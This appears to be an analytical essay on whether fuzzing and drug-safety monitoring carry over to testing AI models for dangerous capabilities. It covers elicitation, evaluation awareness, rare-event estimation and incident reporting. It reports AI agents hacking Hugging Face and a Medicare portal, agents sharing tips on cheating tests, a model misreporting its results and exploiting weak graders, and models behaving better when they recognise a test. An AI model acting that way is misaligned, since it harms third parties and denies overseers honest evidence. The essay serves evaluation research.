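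People could not have read that many transcripts, so Anthropic used a model to check other models' work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. At one transcript a minute, a person working 1,600 hours a year would have needed about 96 years. Assessors can also have one model generate situations for another and look for disturbing responses. Using models makes a wide search practical, but a model may miss the same things as the model it is checking. Anthropic's search was also less open-ended than its size suggests, because the first scan would have discarded a harmful transcript that showed no sign of internet access.

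Open search is valuable because it can reveal dangers the threat model left out. In July 2026, a cybersecurity evaluation itself became dangerous when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

Barnett and Thiergart had warned of this kind of harm in 2024, when they wrote that a powerful model could do damage during training or internal use, before its release. But a score measures only how well a model attacks its target, and somebody has to look at what happened to learn that the target was real. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January 2026, and the company did not identify it until August.

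### When a model fails the test

Developers who rely on these tests usually reason that if assessors could not get a model to show a dangerous capability, it probably doesn't have one. Let *D* mean that the model can do the dangerous task, *P* that it can do the proxy task, and *S* that it succeeds when assessors test it. The argument is

*D* ⇒ *P* and *P* ⇒ *S*; but not *S*; therefore not *D*.

The logic is valid, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that its premises are often weak. The first is that nobody can do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. This is false if there is another route to the harm, perhaps one that no human would think of. The second requires adequate elicitation, and the GPT-4 Turbo result shows how badly elicitation can fail. Even if both premises hold for an attack on a hospital, they don't rule out harms the assessors never named, so concluding that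 the whole model is safe also requires a complete threat model.

Barnett and Thiergart think assessors might be able to justify these premises for human misuse, if they know the subject as well as the attackers do and can test versions of the model that attackers can't get. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the premises for a model acting on its own. For example, a model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological dangers that human experts had missed.

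They also hold that failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the test reveals a capability the model has. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability, and the test would reveal it nine times out of ten. If the test doesn't reveal it, the chance drops to about 2% (0.02/0.82). If the test would reveal it only one time in ten, the chance drops only to about 18% (0.18/0.98). Assessors have no reliable way of knowing which kind of test they have.

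Since 2024, elicitation has become easier in at least one field, computer security. Carlini and colleagues needed only simple scaffolding, and Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. Easier elicitation helps both assessors and attackers. Newer models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

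Developers also look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the gap between the two would always be long enough to give a useful warning. In March 2026 Anthropic's security team wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later the team published its results for Mythos Preview, which was good at both. The precursor had appeared first, as developers expect, but outsiders had very little time to prepare.

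*Declare and Justify* mainly proposed that regulators should make developers state and defend these assumptions, and stop development if they can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents part of its case as numbered claims. The claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities gets about nine pages, while the claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient" gets about two. Length is a crude measure, but the shorter argument has to support the claim that nobody has overlooked an important path to harm. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Readers can now see which premises to challenge, which is an improvement even if some are still weak.

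### Testing in 2026

Assessors are also running out of tests that are hard enough. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the benchmarks that Carlini and colleagues used, scoring too close to the top for them to measure further progress. They turned to undiscovered flaws in real software, which also meant that the model could not be remembering a published answer. But a flaw is no longer new once somebody has found it, so the next model needs a different test, which makes models harder to compare.

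Outside testers often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks. Outside testers also often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

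Limits on testers' time and access weaken a negative result. By the rule of three, a model that fails a task in 30 independent attempts could still have a success rate of about 10%, and at that rate an attacker would need ten attempts on average. Testers who can only send requests and read the answers may also be unable to tell whether a model can't do something or is refusing to. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers more time and, where the stakes justify it, access to the model's internal workings or to versions without safeguards.

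Developers mostly provide this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that testing should begin during training, because a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm long before its release.

Evaluators' access has improved at one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Another METR team had already agreed to review Anthropic's case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked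 their review or cut parts of it, but it removed nothing.

Anthropic raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that "low" was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a test of its aims may simply have learned in training how to pass.

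Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

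## Do the software lessons carry over to AI models?

Fuzzing has exposed tens of thousands of bugs that planned tests missed, so it is natural to propose the same treatment for AI models: give a model an enormous number of varied inputs, let a machine flag the dangerous responses, and stop when the search runs dry. The proposal depends on six premises, all roughly true of the programs that people fuzz:

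1. The space of behaviour is too large to specify.
2. Trials are cheap.
3. A machine can recognise failures.
4. Testers can measure the progress of the search.
5. The product does not react to being tested.
6. Developers can fix a failure once they find it, and it stays fixed.

The proposal can still work without some of these. Without the fourth, a search could still find dangers, but nobody would know when to stop. Without the fifth, a model might pass only because it recognised the test.

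### Premise 1: behaviour is too large to specify

Testers don't write down an expected result for every path through a program, and language models vary even more because they can answer the same request differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once.

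A threat model can pick out a few harms that matter, but it does not help with the harms it leaves out. Developers publish general descriptions of how their models should behave. For example, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a rule from Anthropic's constitution for Claude that the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. People can understand that rule, but they can't turn it into an expected result for every conversation. The premise that testers can't specify every expected result in advance therefore holds more strongly for AI models than for most software.

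### Premise 2: trials are cheap

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to fuzzing on this scale. It collected a billion responses from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by sampling 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts. No answer was longer than 50 tokens, or a few dozen words.

Dangerous capabilities are more likely to show up when a powerful model works on a long task, and those trials are expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per benchmark task. At that price, 10,000 trials would cost about $265,000, and if none of them failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million trials and about $80 million, whereas a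 fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second can run three million in 50 minutes.

Those are list prices, and the cost of a given level of ability will probably fall. But assessors most need to test the newest models, which are usually the most expensive, and trials that involve human experts won't get cheaper in the same way. So the premise holds with changes, because assessors can fuzz short answers but have to choose their trials of long tasks carefully, as drug researchers do.

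### Premise 3: a machine can recognise failures

This premise holds for exploits with almost no change. A computer can run a model's attack and check whether it takes control of the program, which is why Anthropic's team could automatically grade attacks on a thousand open-source projects.

Nobody can check biological assistance this way. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both the time estimates and the feasibility scores are expert judgements. Testing whether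 a plan works would require carrying it out in a laboratory, which would itself be hazardous if the organism were dangerous.

Assessors often use a language model to grade answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choice between two chatbot answers matched human experts' choice 85% of the time, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing chatbots, but a search for rare failures needs a far lower error rate. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of reporting at least one harmful answer after grading 10,000 harmless answers to a request.

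Angell and colleagues used a model to grade answers, so some of the harmful answers they counted could be false alarms. Their results for the model Olmo-3-7B suggest that false alarms were rare. Olmo-3-7B answered each request 10,000 times, and the grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests. If the grader's mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 answers in 100,000. It could have made mistakes more often on the other models' answers.

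Graders can also be right when people think they are wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case in which a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating. peralice skimmed the work, believed the model's description of it, and thought the grader was wrong to flag it. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

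The usual answer to these worries is to measure a grader's error rate on a sample that people have labelled and correct for it, which works for common failures. But to confirm an error rate below 2 in 100,000, people would have to read about 150,000 harmless answers and find no false alarms. This method therefore fails for biological assistance, and for most other behaviour it works only when failures are much more common than the grader's mistakes.

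### Premise 4: testers can measure progress

Line coverage is useless for a neural network, because the network runs practically the same code whatever the input. In 2017 Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. A neural network is made up of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. They counted a neuron as covered once a test had pushed its number above a chosen threshold:

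neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons.

Their tool altered images to activate neurons that earlier tests had not, and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. It found thousands of mistakes, including one in which a steering network turned a car towards a guard rail when the image was slightly darker. In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures of coverage in *DeepGauge*, including one that divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many of those sections the tests reach.

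The mistakes were real, but coverage may not have helped to find them, because the tool also searched directly for disagreements. In 2019 Li and colleagues found no strong link between coverage and the number of ordinary images that a network misclassified. A year later, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that generating tests to raise neuron coverage made them reveal fewer defects and look less natural. This makes sense because one neuron may contribute to many unrelated behaviours, so activating it once tests hardly any of them, whereas a line of code that no test has run is a definite gap.

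In 2019 Kim, Feldt and Yoo suggested instead measuring how far a network's activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model's internal activity to estimate the probability of a rare event, but someone has to specify the event first.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, measure the tests instead of the model. They put dangers on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test detects, which gives a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *r* per level, the chance of missing that a model at level *y* has passed a threshold *y*\* is

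exp(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)).

With *r* = 0.5, a model two levels past the threshold would have a 37% chance of going unnoticed. The formula can help assessors decide where to add tests, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such detection rates are usually hard to estimate. Dangers that nobody has written a test for do not appear on the scale.

### A Good-Turing count of 10,000 transcripts

The Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, needs no access to a model's neurons. Suppose an assessor collects 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent doing office work and sorts each by the most unusual thing the agent did. There are 140 categories. Twelve of them contain exactly one transcript, such as the one in which the agent emailed a user's colleague to ask for a password, and five contain exactly two. The estimated chance that the next transcript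 belongs in a new category is

12/10,000 = 0.12%.

The standard error is about √(12 + 2 × 5)/10,000, or 0.05%, so the true figure is probably between 0.03% and 0.21%. If every new kind of harm would get its own category, the chance that the next transcript reveals a new kind is probably also at most 0.21%. The assessor can get this useful limit without naming any harm in advance.

This limit applies to one more transcript, but an agent may do a million tasks a day, and up to about 2,100 of those could fall outside every category in the sample. The estimate also puts no limit on how many categories are missing or how bad they are. The 0.12% might be one odd behavior or a thousand different ones, and it might include an attempt to steal money. The estimate also doesn't limit how often the agent will do something already on the list, such as asking for passwords.

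The estimate depends heavily on how people group the agent's behaviours, whereas a program's code determines which inputs follow the same path. If the assessor had used only "finished", "failed" and "refused", no category would have contained exactly one transcript and the estimate would have been zero. If she had treated every transcript as unique, the estimate would have been 100%. A harm that the sorter files under "sent an email" will never count as new. The estimate also applies only to transcripts like those in the sample, so it gives no limit for attackers, users with new tools, or anything the agent does only when it believes nobody is checking.

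### Forecasting a named behaviour

If assessors can name the behaviour they fear, they can estimate how often it will occur on a much larger scale than they tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a particular query produces the behaviour, which may be tiny without being zero. They measure this for each query in a small set, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate from how those values rise as the number of queries grows. Their formula is

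−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *Q*(*n*) is roughly the probability for the riskiest of *n* queries, and *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the data.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The logarithm (to base 10) of that probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts (a logarithm of about −2.7), and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60 (about −1.8). A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

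Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They did not test forecasts beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They also assumed that future queries would resemble the tested ones, but adaptive attackers will try to find queries that don't.

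To estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But harmless-looking changes in the query's wording shifted the probability by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

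Methods like this depend on realistic examples of the rare behaviour, which Xun and colleagues show are hard to produce. They compared several methods on 21 tasks with behaviours as simple as using a profane word, for which they had many real examples. The methods that used little compute produced examples unlike the real ones. Training the model on real examples worked best, but finding those examples by ordinary sampling took around a million runs.

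| Method | What the assessor must choose first | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | One harm | The highest rate consistent with a clean result |
| Good-Turing | A way to sort behaviour | The chance that the next transcript is of a new kind |
| Jones and colleagues | One behaviour | The danger from the riskiest of many more queries |
| Angell and colleagues | One behaviour and a grader | Its probability for a particular query |

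The fourth premise holds with changes. Assessors can measure, and sometimes forecast, progress towards a named behaviour. For unnamed behaviours they have only a count, which depends on how they group those behaviours.

### Premise 5: the product does not react to being tested

A program seldom behaves better while it is being fuzzed. In one exception, Volkswagen engineers cheated an official emissions test by programming diesel cars to recognise it and pollute less while it lasted. A language model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

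*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The scores depend partly on the materials. In one comparison, every model rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, apparently because of their style.

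The best defence of the premise is that a model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in open models, recognising a test was only weakly connected to behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) surveys the evidence and describes it as mixed. In one experiment, models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. In others, such thoughts made a model refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions.

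The effect may depend on the purpose the model infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that someone was testing its abilities than when it wrote that someone was testing its limits.

Some of the latest models do behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one test that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, peralice added a line at the start saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the figure fell from 34% to 7%. This was a few days' work on a single test, and the model was told about the benchmark instead of working it out. But when Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, it also found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that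 the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it is behaving differently because it recognises a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to write code slightly differently in tests. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from its reasoning, but the difference in its code remained. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

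The premise fails, and running more tests won't fix that if the model recognises all of them. This mostly weakens results in which the tests found nothing wrong. A model that breaks into a program during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. But if it behaves well in a million tests, the rule of three limits how often it misbehaves only in situations that look to it like tests. Assessors can at least measure how much the model's behaviour changes by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did.

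### Premise 6: a failure stays fixed

Once the clinic's programmer corrects the leap-year rule, the form rejects 29 February 1900 every time. An AI model has no such line of code to correct, so developers usually retrain it, which can change other behaviour too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse. But Sonnet 5 was slightly easier to get to misbehave by giving it harmful standing instructions or writing the beginning of its answer.

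Fixes can break other things in both software and AI models, so regression tests are useful for both. AI developers can save every prompt that caused trouble and try it on each new model, but a single pass is weak evidence of a fix when the model's answers vary. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, 100 attempts will produce no failures about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), even if the developer has fixed nothing. It takes about 300 attempts without a failure to show that the rate has probably fallen below 1%, and a different wording of the same request may still cause the failure.

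A model may also have learned to recognise the test instead of dropping the behaviour. Across the whole benchmark peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. Fable 5.2, peralice tentatively concluded, lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and mainly avoids traps it can recognise.

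The premise holds for AI models with changes. It is most reliable for repairs outside the model, since those are ordinary software. If an agent misuses a company's payment system, the company can take away its access, and that fix does not depend on how the model is trained next. However, the access controls must be free of flaws, and the strongest models are now very good at finding such flaws.

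## Do the drug-safety lessons carry over to AI models?

Drug regulators keep collecting evidence after approval because trials miss some harms. AI developers also test models on a small scale before releasing them to enormous numbers of people, and several groups of researchers want to monitor AI similarly.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for adverse event reporting. They would require AI developers to tell the government about a short list of severe events, such as security breaches, and let anyone else report lesser harms voluntarily. They would also protect people who report promptly and honestly, as American aviation does. A pilot who reports a mistake through aviation's confidential scheme can keep a flying certificate the regulator might otherwise suspend.

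Gailmard and colleagues prefer a short list because vague duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. This is reasonable, but drug reporting is useful partly because nobody has to name the harms beforehand. With a short list, officials would probably learn of a new kind of harm only through the voluntary reports.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) adapts five practices from drug safety to medical AI: studies after approval, case reports, standard terms, tests of causation, and published lists of known harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls for outside monitoring of how AI affects people at different ages. It argues that developers' testers are mostly adult professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused elderly person will respond to a chatbot.

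These proposals depend on six premises, all roughly true of most drugs:

1. Harm arrives in many small, separate cases before it becomes large.
2. Someone notices the harm and reports it.
3. Use can be counted.
4. The product stays the same while evidence builds.
5. Investigators can work out the cause.
6. The product can be withdrawn.

### Small cases before a large one

Wrong medical advice and invented legal precedents harm people one at a time, so regulators can learn from the first cases. A catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, might happen without any earlier cases to learn from.

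Suppose a regulator acts after *k* reports of some kind of incident. If people report a share *d* of the incidents, and a share *q* of the incidents are catastrophes, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens before the regulator acts is about

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*k*/*d*).

If a regulator waits for ten reports and one incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe, the chance that a catastrophe has happened by the tenth report is 1% when people report every incident. When they report only 6%, the median figure for drug reactions, ten reports represent about 167 incidents and the chance rises to 15%. If one incident in five is a catastrophe, the chance is 89% even if people report every incident.

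This premise therefore holds for everyday harms but not for deliberate mass killing, which assessors have to consider before release. AI agents that break into other people's systems are somewhere in between. The cases that came to light in 2026 were far from catastrophic and served as a warning to developers and governments, but nobody knows how many such warnings will come before a disaster.

### Who notices the harm

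A patient who gets a rash from a drug can report it, but someone who uses a model to plan a crime will hide that use, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. When a model's own actions cause harm, the developer may be the only one able to detect it.

In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

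The delays are clearest in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian* and others. The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it about two months later, in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. It took almost another month to tell anyone in the government, emailing a public inbox at the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency read the email the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence directorate on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

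How a company classifies an incident can also affect how quickly the public hears about it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, SiliconANGLE reports. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the company's tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered this misalignment similar to examples it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

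On 16 September OpenAI published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. A month later it disclosed four more incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. These disclosures are useful, but a company that publishes nothing may have had no incidents, not looked for any, or kept quiet about them.

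### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophe, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

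Based on the published facts, the Medicare breach would probably fall below both thresholds. Williams and Scurrell blame high legal thresholds and commercial pressure for the many incidents that go uncounted. Even if the 15-day limit had applied, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August. A deadline that runs from discovery speeds up reporting but gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents.

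SB 53 does address models that a company uses only internally, which are a hard case because they have no customers who could complain. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that an internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials learn from these summaries what the developer thinks could go wrong, but they still depend on the developer to notice when something does go wrong.

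Public databases depend mainly on what has already reached the news. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories. One of its machine-written entries, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes breaches at the companies Hugging Face and Modal, but explains its label by saying that no direct harm had occurred.

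*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies anonymously shared only two more. Anthropic may simply publish the most, so a regulator that counted these cases might wrongly conclude that its models are the most dangerous.

The second premise holds for harms that users can see and want to report. It holds for hidden misuse and internal models only if the developer looks for the harm and has to report what it finds.

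### How often people use it

As with drug reports, a count of incidents means little without a count of use. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 count was 2.4 times the 2023 count. If AI use grew by a larger factor over the same period, and the same share of incidents reached the news, each use became safer on average.

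Data on driverless cars show how misleading news reports can be. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

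The researchers also used each record to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while every month had at least one official collision report. Someone with only the database would not have known that collisions were reported in those months.

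When drug analysts don't know how many people take a drug, they can partly compensate by comparing each harm's share of the reports across drugs. This works with millions of reports written in standard medical terms, but 1,200 news stories about products as different as chatbots and cars are far too few.

A company that hosts a model can count its use much more precisely than anyone can count the tablets patients swallow, but nobody can count the use of downloaded models. For deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked eight popular tools on a code-sharing site. The third premise is therefore stronger for hosted models than for drugs, but it fails for downloaded models.

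### Logs that drug regulators never had

When someone takes a hay fever tablet at home, usually nobody records what happens next. A company that hosts a model can keep a log of nearly every request and answer. It can later search the log for harms that nobody reported, including ones that nobody knew to look for at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, by searching old records for the kind of failure that the Hugging Face incident had revealed.

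Chatbot logs do not show what people do after a conversation ends. An insurer's records can connect a prescription with a later heart attack, but a chatbot's log may contain bad medical advice without showing whether the user followed it. Logs are much better evidence about agents, because their harmful actions may be logged.

Reading the logs also exposes people's private lives. Suppose users have a billion conversations a day with a model, and ten of them involve planning a serious attack. If an automated scan catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a million, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Staff would have to read more than 100 innocent people's conversations for each real plan they found.

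In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom. They mention a proposal to monitor only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would protect most private conversations but miss a lone attacker with an ordinary account.

Regulators could learn a good deal without reading any conversations. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's statistics office receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. An AI regulator could follow Sentinel, the American drug monitoring system, by sending every developer the same question, such as how many agents had tried to log in to systems outside their task. Each developer would search its own logs and return only totals. The regulator would need a way to check the answers, since a developer might search carelessly or have reason to report a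 low number.

### A product that keeps changing

The version of an AI model that caused harm may be gone before enough reports have accumulated. Merck sold the same molecule, rofecoxib, for five years before withdrawing it, but an AI developer may replace a model after a few months. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals may not even know when a supplier changes a model's weights.

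Heavy use can make up for the short life of each model version. If a model has 10 million conversations a day, causes some harm once in 100,000 conversations, and people report 1% of the cases, ten reports will arrive in about ten days. But this works only if the harm is immediate. Williams and Scurrell worry about emotional dependence on AI companions and the loss of skills, which may take months to develop while the user uses several versions.

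Investigators can also pool evidence. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of medical summary. Summaries of each kind occasionally leave something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the errors, they discover that the model fails on very long records. Investigators could also combine reports across versions of a model if each report names the version, as Balendran and colleagues recommend. But a large pool of reports about older, safer versions could hide a sudden problem in the newest one.

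The fourth premise is false as stated, but monitoring can still detect harms that appear quickly. To detect harms that appear slowly, researchers would have to follow users over time rather than follow individual model versions.

### Finding the cause

Doctors sometimes check whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping the drug and seeing whether the symptoms go away. They may also give it again, which can be dangerous. Balendran and colleagues suggest that engineers do the equivalent for AI by rerunning the system under the same conditions, then removing or changing one component at a time.

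If the developer has kept the old version of the model and the full record of a conversation, its engineers can repeat that conversation many times without hurting anyone. If the model was acting as an agent, they also need to know which tools it used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that had access to a user's computer and made changes that left the computer unusable. Without a record of the agent's commands, the owner might have blamed the failure on a broken disk.

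Investigators can rerun a model to learn why it gave an answer, but not to learn whether the answer caused what happened next. Williams and Scurrell describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming dependent on an AI companion. Investigators can study the chatbot's replies, but they cannot observe what would have happened without them. As with rofecoxib and heart attacks, they would need to compare many users with similar people who did not use the product. For a deliberate attack, they would have to judge whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model.

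Investigators can often establish the cause of harm more easily with an AI model than with a drug if the model itself did the damage. If the harm came about through a person's decisions, establishing the cause is at least as hard as with a drug.

### Taking a model back

A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes, while a recalled drug may stay in people's homes for years. But the company can't switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded, and those copies never expire.

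Abraham and colleagues contrast Uber's self-driving cars with deepfake tools. Uber suspended its driverless operations immediately after one of its cars killed someone in 2018. Deepfake tools had been copied thousands of times before any government acted, and nobody could recall those copies. The researchers found fewer deepfake incidents than expected after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but no such improvement after later international agreements and laws. This evidence is weak because the figures depend on news reports and rough estimates of use, but it fits the idea that governments can still reduce harm by acting through the platforms that spread it.

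The sixth premise holds better for hosted models than for drugs but fails for downloadable ones. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs stronger evidence beforehand, because monitoring might reveal a harm that the developer can no longer stop.

### Staged release and conditional approval

AI developers sometimes release a model to a few users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This allows some use before the evidence is complete, as conditional approval does for a drug.

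Conditional approval gets a drug to patients who cannot wait for proof, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time to fix flaws. Developers can also learn from early users, but the companies and programmers who received the model were unlikely to misuse it, so a month without an attack by them would be almost no evidence of what criminals would do.

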